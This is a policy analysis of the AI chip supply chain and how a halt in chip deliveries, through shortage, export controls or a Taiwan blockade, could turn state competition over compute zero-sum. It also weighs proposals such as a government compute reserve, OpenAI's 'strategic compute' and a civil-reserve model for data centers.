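# How a chip supply crisis could escalate state competition over AI

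## How AI chips are made and what could interrupt the supply

Advanced artificial intelligence depends on computing power, or compute, and nearly all of that compute comes from specialized chips that a few companies make in a few places. Governments now treat those chips as a source of national strength. The United States restricts their sale to China, China is spending heavily to make its own, and officials in both countries regard a lead in AI as a military and economic asset. A chip supply crisis would be a large, sudden and lasting fall in deliveries of new AI chips. No such crisis has happened worldwide. The worry is that one would intensify the rivalry, because governments that can no longer buy more compute might reserve or ration what exists, take control of the companies that hold it, deny it to others or, at the extreme, attack it. How serious this risk is depends first on what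 could stop the flow of chips and how long a stop would last.

### From design to cluster

An AI chip is a processor designed to multiply large grids of numbers, which is most of the computation involved in training a model or running it for users. It does thousands of multiplications at once, while a laptop's main processor does only a few. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google has its own line, called TPUs. Data centers receive these chips as packages, each containing one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that compute, next to stacks of memory that supply them with numbers.

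American companies design most AI chips. The main designers are Nvidia, AMD and Google, which works with Broadcom. None of them owns a factory that could make these chips, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry prints the design onto silicon discs, called wafers, using lithography machines that project patterns of light onto the wafer one layer at a time. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it.

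TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, is the most important foundry. It makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank that argues for tighter limits on chip sales to China, but its production figures come mostly from company statements and industry analysts. TSMC labels its manufacturing processes in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer and finer processes. Its 3 nm lines make the logic for Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's seventh-generation TPU.

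AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes from other firms. Manufacturers make it by stacking ordinary memory dies so that data can move in and out much faster. Three companies dominate the memory business: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron, an American company with large plants in Taiwan and Japan. In the 1990s there were more than 20 significant producers.

Packaging joins logic and memory chips on a single base. TSMC dominates this step too, largely in Taiwan, with a technique called CoWoS that nearly every major AI chip uses. TSMC has begun making chips in Arizona, but they go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, according to *TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 article in the technology business newsletter Stratechery. So making chips in Arizona does not yet give the United States a supply independent of Taiwan. After packaging, contract manufacturers, many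 of them Taiwanese, mount the chips in servers, and cloud companies connect thousands of chips or more into a cluster that can work on one job.

The step with the least capacity limits total output. *AI瓶颈大辩论*, 鲍's Chinese account of a debate between two chip analysts, notes that having plenty of GPUs and memory doesn't help if substrates, capacitors or wafer testing run short. The bottleneck also changes over time. CNAS identifies it as packaging in 2023, electric power for data centers in 2024 and 2025, and logic wafers and memory in 2026.

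### Why a new fab takes years

A fab needs clean rooms, because one speck of dust can ruin a chip, and clean rooms are slow to build. CNAS estimates that an advanced fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes more. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that it takes two to three. At the time, TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on plant and equipment that year, but Wei expected this to add almost nothing to output in 2026, a little in 2027 and a good deal only in 2028 and 2029.

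Chipmakers are cautious about adding capacity, which lengthens the wait for new supply. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are buildings and machines, which lose value whether or not orders arrive, so a fab that opens during a slump can lose money for years. TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, just after the release of ChatGPT had set off the AI boom, and Stratechery traces the later shortage directly to that dip. Memory makers, which had seen overbuilding bankrupt several competitors in earlier cycles, also cut back in those two years, when they were selling at a loss.

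Chip designers also cannot easily switch foundries. Samsung and Intel both run advanced ones, but adapting a chip to a new foundry's process takes years, and few customers have wanted to try.

TSMC is building fast. It raised its 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, and *台积电法说会*, 张's account of the company's October call with investors, reports nearly 25 construction projects under way. The second Arizona fab should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2028. Over the next few years, the company plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad. This expansion will ease a shortage but do much less to reduce the industry's concentration in Taiwan.

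### Four kinds of interruption

Sometimes orders grow faster than output, even though the factories keep working and usually make more chips each year. Buyers without large budgets or long contracts, such as university researchers, young companies and makers of cheap electronics, then can't get enough chips until new fabs open or demand eases, which can take several years.

Accidents and natural disasters disable particular plants, and the record so far is fairly reassuring. When a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines running again within ten hours. After a fire in March 2021 at a plant in Naka, Japan, where Renesas makes chips for cars, the company needed about three months to regain its former output. In cases like these, the plant's customers lose supply for days or months, and competitors cover part of the gap if they have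 idle lines. No disaster has yet wrecked several clean rooms at an advanced fab. If an earthquake did that to TSMC's fabs in Tainan, repairs could take as long as new construction, and most of the world's AI companies would lose supply.

A state can also cut off a buyer on purpose if companies under its control hold a chokepoint, a step that few others can perform. Only the target goes short, for as long as the policy lasts or until the target can make a substitute, and other buyers may end up with more. China is the current example, because of American export rules. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, found both of China's routes to Nvidia compute running short in November 2026: renting chips in data centers abroad, and buying the weaker models that American rules allow. Black-market prices for B300 racks had climbed to $2.8 million. Meanwhile,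 *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (华尔街见闻, 2026) reports that about 300 megawatts of capacity that overseas customers had been renting needed new tenants. How quickly a cut-off hurts depends on the step. A ban on finished chips hurts immediately, while a ban on lithography machines leaves the target's existing fabs running and hurts years later, when the fabs that would have used the machines fail to open.

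A blockade of Taiwan or a war over it would disrupt supply to almost every buyer at once. A blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them, since Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' worth of natural gas. After power and materials returned, new chips would take at least three months to reach customers, because a wafer spends about that long in an advanced fab. War could destroy the plants, and Stratechery points out that Chinese missiles could do it without an invasion. The world would then have to rebuild the capacity elsewhere. The usual estimate of two to four years looks like a minimum, because it assumes that TSMC's engineers and suppliers are available to do the work. China would lose the least access to the best AI chips because it already gets few of them, which bears on what each government would want from a halt in production.

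The size of the loss is easy to underestimate because output is growing so quickly. In June 2026, JPMorgan estimated shipments of new AI chips at 10.1 million in 2025, 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027 (reported by The Information and cited in Parekh (2026), in *AI*). If deliveries stopped at the start of 2027, the installed chips would keep working, but the world would miss out on almost nine-tenths as many chips that year as it had received in the previous two years combined.

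Estimates of the economic damage cover far more than AI. Rhodium Group, a research firm, calculated in 2022 that a blockade of Taiwan would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or any military response. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a war at about $10 trillion, a tenth of world output, and that of a blockade at about half as much. These estimates model events that have never happened, and they rely on guesses about how long other industries could carry on without Taiwanese chips. The 2021 chip shortage suggests that the knock-on losses are large compared with the value of the chips. According to CNAS, unfinished cars sat on factory lots that year because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars, at an estimated cost to the industry of $210 billion.

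### The shortage of 2026

The tight market of 2026 is the nearest observed case, but it is weak evidence about a sudden stop in supply because output never fell. JPMorgan estimated that AI companies and cloud providers were on course to receive about 60 percent more chips than in 2025. The shortage was severe by the industry's standards, but it arose only because buyers wanted even more chips than that.

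TSMC's Wei said in November 2025 that demand for advanced chips was about three times what the company could produce. Use of its 3 nm lines rose from around 70 percent of capacity early that year to near 100 percent by the end, and at times higher, partly because TSMC put off maintenance. Customers had booked the newer 2 nm capacity through 2028 and had filled a planned fourth fab in Arizona before the company broke ground. TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. All these figures come from CNAS, and the threefold figure may overstate real demand, because buyers who fear a shortage tend to order more than they need. They did so after the pandemic, and chipmakers that expanded to meet the double-booked orders were left with idle capacity.

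Memory was in equally short supply. Some prices for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, rose by more than 600 percent during 2025, and prices for flash memory, which stores data, rose by more than 300 percent. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) worsened the shortage for buyers of other memory, since a gigabyte of it uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Analysts expected the world PC market to shrink by 11 percent in 2026 and the smartphone market by 13 percent. The head of SK Hynix said the shortage could last until 2030.

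Rental prices are perhaps the best gauge of how scarce AI chips are, because most AI developers rent at least some of their chips. Rents normally fall as a chip ages, but the H100, an Nvidia chip that had been on the market since the start of the boom, cost more to rent in the spring of 2026 than it had several years earlier. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis described how hard it was to find a cluster to rent. By early September, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, up 22 percent in a month, according to data from the trading platform Ornn reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Companies that could not get enough of the newest chips were using older ones instead. AI companies also rationed their customers' usage. Anthropic, for example, tightened its limits at peak hours.

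### Talk of a glut

By late autumn part of this had reversed. In mid-October TSMC still saw no sign of a reversal, telling investors that demand exceeded supply and that 2027 would be tighter than 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*. But a week later SemiAnalysis judged that there was already some surplus of GPUs and that electric power was harder to get than chips, a view that reached Chinese investors through 金融界's *SemiAnalysis：现在GPU过剩 2028年数据中心就过剩了* (2026).

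Rents for AI chips then fell. SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centers, cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell generation from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Parekh reports that Anthropic decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply", and its *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* mentioned a possible glut in 2027. In *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers told the same outlet that some AI startups had taken on more servers than they could use.

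How far chip rents fell depends on the measure. The Information reported the largest drop, 30 to 40 percent within weeks on some multi-year contracts, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for Nvidia's top chips, the B300 and GB300, fell 10 percent in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of those contracts. H100 rents in late November were still nearly 60 percent higher than a year earlier, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). The memory shortage had not eased, and Hively (2026), in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, still blamed scarce DRAM for soaring graphics card prices.

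财联社 attributes the fall in GPU rental prices to the new American export order, which left a temporary surplus of chips in the United States, and to higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers. Developers don't bid for chips when they have no powered building to put them in, so some of the "glut" reflected a shortage of powered data centers. More capacity was also coming, including 3 gigawatts that SpaceX was building. Large clusters stayed scarce, however. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that only groups of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters cost more. Musk has an interest in saying so because SpaceX rents out chips, though the company was also looking to rent chips itself.

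Forecasters disagree about what comes next. In the debate that 鲍 describes, Ben Bajarin expects supply to be tightest in 2027 and close to balance with demand in 2028. Jay Goldberg expects the new fabs to open together in 2028 and the duplicate orders to vanish, as in past cycles. Either way, relief comes from new plants or from chips that would have gone to buyers a government has shut out. A halt in production would remove the first source altogether, and because the advanced lines are already full, there is no idle fab to replace one that stops.

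## How a halt in new chips changes what governments compete for

Governments can compete over the AI chips already in working data centers, the installed stock, or over the chips that factories deliver in a given period, the new supply. One equation connects the two:

*next year's stock = this year's stock − failures + deliveries*

The equation also applies to a single state, with an added term for chips gained from or lost to other holders. These transfers cancel out worldwide. When deliveries stop, a state can add to its chips only by getting them from other holders.

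The amount of computing power available currently depends far more on deliveries of new chips than on anything else. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, so each year adds roughly 230 units of computing power for every 100 already installed. The pace may be easing. According to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If growth in the stock slowed to that rate, each year would add 150 units for every 100 installed.

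It is harder to guess how fast the stock would shrink in a halt. According to CNAS (2025), buyers usually replace a chip after three to four years, but a replaced chip often still works, and owners keep old chips when new ones are scarce. Meta has extended the planned life of some older data centers for this reason. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites Google executives who said that even the company's eight-year-old chips were in full use. A halt would also take time to have an effect, because chips that have left the factory still need to be installed.

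### A worked example

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, and one state holds 20 of them and wants 40. If factories deliver 200 units this year and no existing chips fail, the state needs only a tenth of the new units, and nobody else has to give anything up. But the world total is now 300, so the state's share falls from 20 percent to 13, even though it got all the compute it wanted. If factories deliver nothing, the state has to get its 20 units from the other holders, which is a quarter of the 80 they have.

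A different state might want a share of the world's compute, such as 40 percent, whatever the total. The table shows what each aim requires, and also covers a case in which factories keep delivering chips but the state can't buy them.

| Deliveries | To hold 40 units, the state needs | To hold a 40 percent share, it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 200, open to all buyers | 20 of the 200 new units | 100 of the 200 new units |
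| None | 20 of the 80 units that others hold | 20 of the 80 units that others hold |
| 200, none for this state | 20 of the 280 units that others hold | 100 of the 280 units that others hold |

While chip output grows, a state that wants more compute can easily get it from new production, but a state that wants a larger share of the world's compute can gain only if someone else's share falls. In a halt, the two aims become the same. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and a state with 20 wants 40. With no new chips, 40 units is also 40 percent of the total, so the state would need 20 of the 80 units that others hold. Chip failures make this slightly worse. If 5 percent of all chips failed during the year, the state would have 19 units and would need 21 of the 76 that others still had.

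Real governments hold both aims. The European Union mostly wants more compute. Its plan for AI "gigafactories" is meant to give it large clusters in the first place, and *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that construction had not begun more than a year after the announcement. American policy toward China has focused on relative gains, meaning how much the United States gains compared with China. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes the Biden administration's controls as an attempt to maximize the American advantage in compute, and proposes holding that advantage at a fixed, favorable level instead. A fixed ratio lets both countries grow as long as there are new chips to divide. In a halt there are none, and Europe's wish for more compute would become a claim on chips that somebody else, most likely an American company, already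 has.

### Is chip allocation already zero-sum?

CNAS wrote in May 2026 that "current chip allocation is zero-sum", meaning that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American and allied buyers. According to the same paper, the output of AI compute more than triples each year. Both can be true, because fabs that companies decided on years ago limit this year's deliveries. A chip delivered to one buyer this year is unavailable to the others, but every buyer can still end the year with more chips than it had at the start. The zero-sum claim therefore applies to the 200 new units in the example and not to the total stock.

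According to IFP, making new chips for China takes chips from American customers only if both sets of orders need the same input, that input is scarce, and American orders would otherwise have used it. IFP judged that all three conditions very likely held in 2026 for new production of the H200, an older Nvidia chip that Washington had agreed to let China buy. H200s use the same type of memory stack as the newer B200, so if the supply of those stacks could not grow, the United States would lose 1.7 units of computing power in B200s for every unit made for China in H200s. There was something close to a natural test in March 2026, when regulatory delays held up sales to China and Nvidia reportedly moved the factory capacity to its next generation of chips, which American firms had already ordered.

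IFP found only weak public evidence that American buyers would lose out if Nvidia sold China the H200s already in its warehouse. Nvidia had about 700,000 of them in late 2025 and sold only 23,000 chips of that generation in the last quarter of the year, although some Americans might have bought them at the price offered to China. The autumn's falling rents and unsold servers weaken the claim a little further, since selling China chips that nobody else wants does not deprive other buyers.

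AI's growing share of TSMC's output is pushing the market toward CNAS's description, though. AI companies used to get more chips by outbidding phone makers for space in TSMC's fabs. SemiAnalysis, whose estimates IFP cites, expected AI to take about 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. After that, AI companies will mostly be bidding against each other. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), already describes the race as one of "cornering a physical resource". That phrase fits a halt better than a market where the resource more than doubles every year.

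### Who holds the compute

The most detailed estimates come from the research group Epoch AI. Its *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that the United States has acquired 72 percent of compute since 2022 and China about 10 percent, including chips made in China. That leaves about 18 percent for everyone else. The American lead is still growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (何映辰, 2026) reports that the United States took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026. China's share is higher when measured by number of chips, at about 18 percent, but many of those chips are weak. The European Union had less than 5 percent of high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who list Australia, Italy and South Korea among the allies with no major publicly known cluster in operation.

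The Chinese figure is the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because it covers only systems that researchers could verify. Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one, while Epoch AI's shares imply about seven to one.

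These figures mostly describe where chips are, and a chip's location doesn't determine who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) makes this point about clusters that customers rent over the internet. Location doesn't determine ownership either. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, some of it abroad. In a halt, the differences between location, ownership and use would matter a lot, because an owner can take back rented compute in a day without moving any chips.

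### What each side could still make

The United States could make some of the silicon. TSMC's first Arizona fab produces 4 nm chips, and Nvidia's Blackwell generation uses a version of that process. TSMC plans five more fabs there as part of a $165 billion investment. But Arizona's chips still go to Taiwan for packaging, and if that stopped, few plants could finish them. American fabs also depend on China. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5 percent of their equipment and materials come from China, which has some 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires.

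China's main chip designer is Huawei, and its main foundry is SMIC, which uses older tools because export controls block the best ones. Huawei aimed to make 600,000 of its top Ascend 910C chips in 2026, according to CEPA. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year, and thinks this could drop to around 1 percent by 2028 if China cannot get foreign memory. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites estimates that American firms would make at least fifty times as much as all Chinese producers in 2026. These estimates all put Chinese output at a small fraction of American output, and they differ partly because they compare different groups of companies.

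Huawei's small output would matter more if other chipmakers produced nothing. Nvidia supplies a little over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If the world's stock tripled during 2026, Huawei's production that year would make up less than 2 percent of the year-end stock. If deliveries from Taiwan then stopped and Huawei kept producing at the same rate, its chips would raise China's share from about 10 percent to a little under 12 percent in a year. This rough calculation assumes that Huawei can still get memory.

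### A halt for everyone and a halt for one side

So a halt that hit every buyer would roughly freeze the present division of compute. The United States would keep its large lead over China but stop widening it, so on this measure alone China has less to lose. But Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the US economy, counting chips of all kinds and the industries that use them.

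The frozen shares of compute also affect where each government would look for more. China could double its compute by acquiring about a ninth of what the rest of the world holds, while the United States would need a quarter of everything outside its borders to grow by a tenth. Washington could find the same amount far more easily by redirecting chips that American companies already own, so in the United States a general halt might first lead to a domestic fight over those chips.

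If a halt hits only one side, that side keeps its existing chips but falls further behind every month. In the example, the excluded state keeps its 20 units while the world total grows to 300, so its share falls from 20 percent to under 7. However, what others hold keeps growing, and the state needs only 7 percent of it to reach 40 units. Smuggling and renting, both of which China has used, can plausibly supply that much.

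On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced rules that bar data centers outside the United States from renting significant computing power to Chinese clients without a license. The rules took effect three days later. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate that such overseas data centers supply about 30 percent of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. IFP had expected this overseas capacity to nearly triple in 2027. Tencent warned that its next generation of models could take longer, and Alibaba said it might scale back its data center plans. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that was to serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

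Domestic supply could not fill the gap. SMIC was already running at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. One analyst expected Chinese companies to compete fiercely for the compute inside the country. In the analyst's view, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were best placed, while start-ups such as Moonshot AI would have to rent from their rivals.

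Beijing caused part of this shortage itself. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report that the government had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. IFP estimates that a million H200s would equal about four times what China could make at home in 2026, so the withheld chips amounted to more than two years of domestic production at that rate. Beijing has been urging firms to use Chinese chips, and it apparently cared more about having a supply that no foreign government could cut off than about getting as much compute as possible.

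### When a war causes the shortage

Suppose China blockades Taiwan, chip deliveries stop, and within a year the American and Chinese governments are seizing each other's computing assets. The shortage may not have caused the seizures. The blockade would also have created a great deal of hostility, which might have led both governments to seize assets even if they had plenty of chips. Statisticians call it confounding when a third factor causes two things, so that they appear together whether or not one causes the other.

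The usual way to separate the effects of a chip shortage from those of hostility between states is to look for cases where only one is present. The car-chip shortage of 2021 began without a war, after carmakers had canceled orders early in the pandemic, and it ended in overbuilding. That is mildly reassuring, but few people thought car chips would decide the balance of power. The 2026 war in Iran is the opposite case. Epoch AI judged in April that even a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute, so scarce chips can explain little of the hostility there.

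China's shortage poses a different problem as evidence that scarcity drives rivalry, because rivalry led to the export controls that produced much of the scarcity. If Beijing retaliates, it may be reacting to Washington singling it out, and it might respond calmly to an equal loss caused by an earthquake.

An earthquake that wrecked several advanced fabs would be the clearest test of whether scarcity itself causes conflict, since nobody could blame a rival for it. In a war over Taiwan, the most useful evidence would probably come from countries that stayed out. If India or Brazil began hoarding chips and quarreling with their suppliers, scarcity would be the likelier explanation. Further evidence would come from whether tensions eased when chips became available again while the fighting went on. This matters because spare chips could ease a conflict that comes from scarcity but would do little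 about one that comes from the war.

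## Building a government reserve of computing power

Spare chips can ease a shortage only if someone has already set them aside. A government could store chips, run its own data centers, or pay cloud companies for the right to take over some of theirs in an emergency. Each option costs money well before any crisis, and in 2026 the US government found it had been late even with its ordinary purchases.

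### What a reserve would cost

Boxed chips are the simplest reserve and probably the least useful. They cost about as much as chips in use and do nothing until someone installs them in servers in a building with enough power and cooling. In late 2026, such buildings were often harder to find than the chips. Boxed chips make more sense as spare parts. If 5 percent of a government's chips failed each year, one spare for every ten would keep its computers at full strength for about two years without new deliveries. Stockpiling components can also work when buyers expect a cut-off. Chinese companies bought large amounts of South Korean high-bandwidth memory in 2024, before American export controls on it took effect.

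Any buyer has to wait its turn for chips. An expert interviewed in the National Academies' *Why experts are calling for a new strategy* advised the Pentagon to work with American chip designers so that it could order each new generation early. The Pentagon would then get chips sooner, but it would still need somewhere to run them.

A government data center comes with power, cooling and staff, and can do secret work from the first day of a crisis. But it takes years to prepare, and its share of the world's compute shrinks quickly while chip factories are running. If a government bought 1 percent of the world's compute and then stopped buying, and the world's stock kept growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, the government would hold 0.3 percent after one year and less than 0.1 percent after two. To keep its 1 percent, it would have to more than triple the reserve every year. Its annual spending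 would grow more slowly than that, because newer chips deliver more computing per dollar, but it would have to keep buying every year.

Leaving the machines idle is expensive too. At the September 2026 rent of $3.28 an hour, an H100 could bring in about $28,700 a year, before the costs of power and the building. A government that left 10,000 of them idle would forgo about $287 million a year in rent.

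A right to call on commercial computers is the cheapest of the three, because private customers pay for the machines until the government needs them. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), released in July 2025, aimed to codify priority access to computing for the Pentagon in a national emergency (Defense One, 2025). It also called for spot and forward markets in compute, mainly to help researchers and start-ups. In a forward market, a government could buy next year's computing at a price agreed today. Such a contract creates no new compute, so in a shortage the government would be taking chips that other customers were using, and the provider may resist or prefer to pay a penalty. Governments would then have to fall back on compulsory priority orders.

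### The intelligence agencies' purchases

In May 2026, the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for American spy agencies, according to a New York Times story republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. Part of the money was for facilities that could support Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need a lot of electricity and liquid cooling. Congress still had to approve the $9 billion. To get computing capacity sooner, the administration was also moving $800 million that Congress had already provided for other purposes.

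This was an attempt to catch up, not to build a reserve, since the agencies wanted to use the chips immediately. The CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because those versions required Grace Blackwell chips. The global shortage was partly responsible, but the agencies had also not budgeted enough in earlier years for buildings that could house such chips. Their classified data centers are physically separate from commercial ones and have stricter security, so even with immediate funding, they would have waited a long time for Amazon and other providers to build new facilities.

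Officials also found a way around the shortage. Anthropic's new model, Mythos, runs best on the new chips but also works on the previous generation. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorized the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model, although the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain threat after a dispute over how the military could use its technology. The two sides were finalizing a classified contract that left out the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" and barred use of the model on Americans' data.

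Scarcity probably helped Anthropic, because the NSA had fewer alternatives than it would have had with newer chips. But the spy agencies were comfortable with the limits anyway, since the law already restricts their surveillance of Americans. The episode shows that software that runs on older chips can partly substitute for a reserve of new ones.

### Did Congress approve the $9 billion?

There is no public confirmation that it did. The most obvious vehicle was the $87.6 billion emergency spending request that the White House sent to Congress on June 24, mainly for the war with Iran and other military priorities. DefenseScoop's *Trump's budget supplemental would secure billions for munitions, emerging defense tech* (2026) lists $12.1 billion in the request for "other classified programs". *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026), from the Center for Strategic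 and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, assumes that only about $1 billion of that was for the war. The remainder could include the $9 billion, but the public request doesn't break down the classified total.

The request then became part of the dispute over the Iran war. In July, House Republicans adopted a $95 billion budget plan by 216 votes to 214 (Associated Press, *House Republicans adopt $95 billion package for the Iran war*, ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026). That vote only allowed a later spending bill to move forward, and CBS News expected a difficult fight in the Senate (*House GOP advances $95 billion plan to fund Iran war*, 2026). War funding was still in dispute on November 20 (Reed, *Iran war funding fight raises threat of December government shutdown*, 2026).

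The regular defense bill for 2027 is another possible route, since it also funds the intelligence agencies. The Senate's version, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a committee draft in mid-November. Approval might never become public, because the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) puts the amounts for intelligence programs in a classified schedule. The only figure it gives is the overall request for the National Intelligence Program, $81.9 billion, to which $9 billion would be a large addition.

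The war also made it harder to pay for AI out of existing budgets. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that the military buys most of its AI software from the same accounts as training and maintenance, which the fighting had drained. Lackey's company sells such software, but the problem applies to any government that waits to buy compute, because a war can increase the need for compute while using up the money for it. Civilian programs were short of money too. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that Darío Gil, who directs the Energy Department's Genesis Mission to apply AI to science, had spent months asking Congress for more.

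### OpenAI's "strategic compute" and the oil reserve

Four days after the news of the $9 billion request, OpenAI proposed a more permanent measure in a letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, argued that the government needs "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and technical staff, ready to run the most advanced models. Lehane's main argument is that new models arrive every few months and new data centers take much longer, so a government that waits for a model before building will always be late. Lehane cites Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model for national security research because it was already in place.

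OpenAI sells the models that such a reserve would run, and the chip shortage was costing it business with the spy agencies. The delays at the agencies still support the timing argument. But the letter doesn't specify the reserve's size or budget, or a rule for when the government would use it, so it is hard to tell whether the benefits would justify the cost.

Lehane compares strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve but acknowledges differences. Congress created the oil reserve in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo. The government keeps crude oil in salt caverns near the Gulf of Mexico and sells or lends it to refiners when supply fails. Many allies hold their own stocks under an agreement to share oil in an emergency.

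Computing can't be stored, so a compute reserve can't work like an oil reserve. Oil left underground for a year is still there, but the computing a chip could have done in an idle year is lost. It makes much more sense to keep the reserve busy with work that can be interrupted, such as scientific simulations, and clear the machines in an emergency. Venado is closer to this model than to an oil reserve.

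Older chips were still in demand in 2026, which weakens the objection that a reserve would age. A government that had bought H100s early would have owned something quite valuable. But old chips may not run the newest models, as the spy agencies discovered. Lehane says the reserve should be "refreshable", which is sensible but makes it a permanent expense. The reserve would be most valuable if deliveries stopped everywhere, especially soon after a refresh, because nobody else could buy newer chips and it would not fall further behind.

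The two reserves would also help different people. Oil from the caverns goes to refiners and lowers prices for everyone, whereas strategic compute, as Lehane describes it, would serve the government. It could keep the NSA running through a shortage without giving hospitals or universities any more computing power.

### An air fleet for computing

Major Katherine Carroll, a Space Force fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a rival proposal in an April 2026 article in The Hill, *The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip crisis*. Carroll worries that the military might suddenly need to retrain its models in a war and lack the classified chips to do it. Carroll wants the government to treat commercial data centers like the planes of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Airlines in that program promise aircraft to the military in an emergency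 and get access to government business in peacetime. The Pentagon has called on them several times, including for the Gulf War of 1990–91 and the evacuation of Kabul in 2021.

Carroll argues that stockpiling would make a shortage worse, because the government would be bidding against companies for chips it didn't yet need. This is true when output is fixed, but the size of the effect depends on how much the government buys. Five large technology companies planned to spend almost $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, most of it for AI, according to CNAS. The spy agencies' $9 billion request is a little over 1 percent of that, and they meant to use the chips rather than stockpile them. A much larger reserve could raise prices noticeably, as could several governments stockpiling at once because each feared the others would buy first. A government could limit the damage by buying during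 a glut, although the $9 billion request shows how easily officials end up asking for money when chips are scarcest.

The air fleet comparison is imperfect because an airliner can carry soldiers much as it carries tourists, but current rules don't allow a commercial data center to run classified work. Foreign nationals may work there, and physical security is lighter. Carroll would rely on software controls that restrict who can see the data and erase it afterward. He notes that Google already uses this approach for sensitive but unclassified government information, but concedes that it isn't foolproof. The government would have to approve and rehearse the arrangement beforehand to avoid spending the first weeks of a war resolving security disputes.

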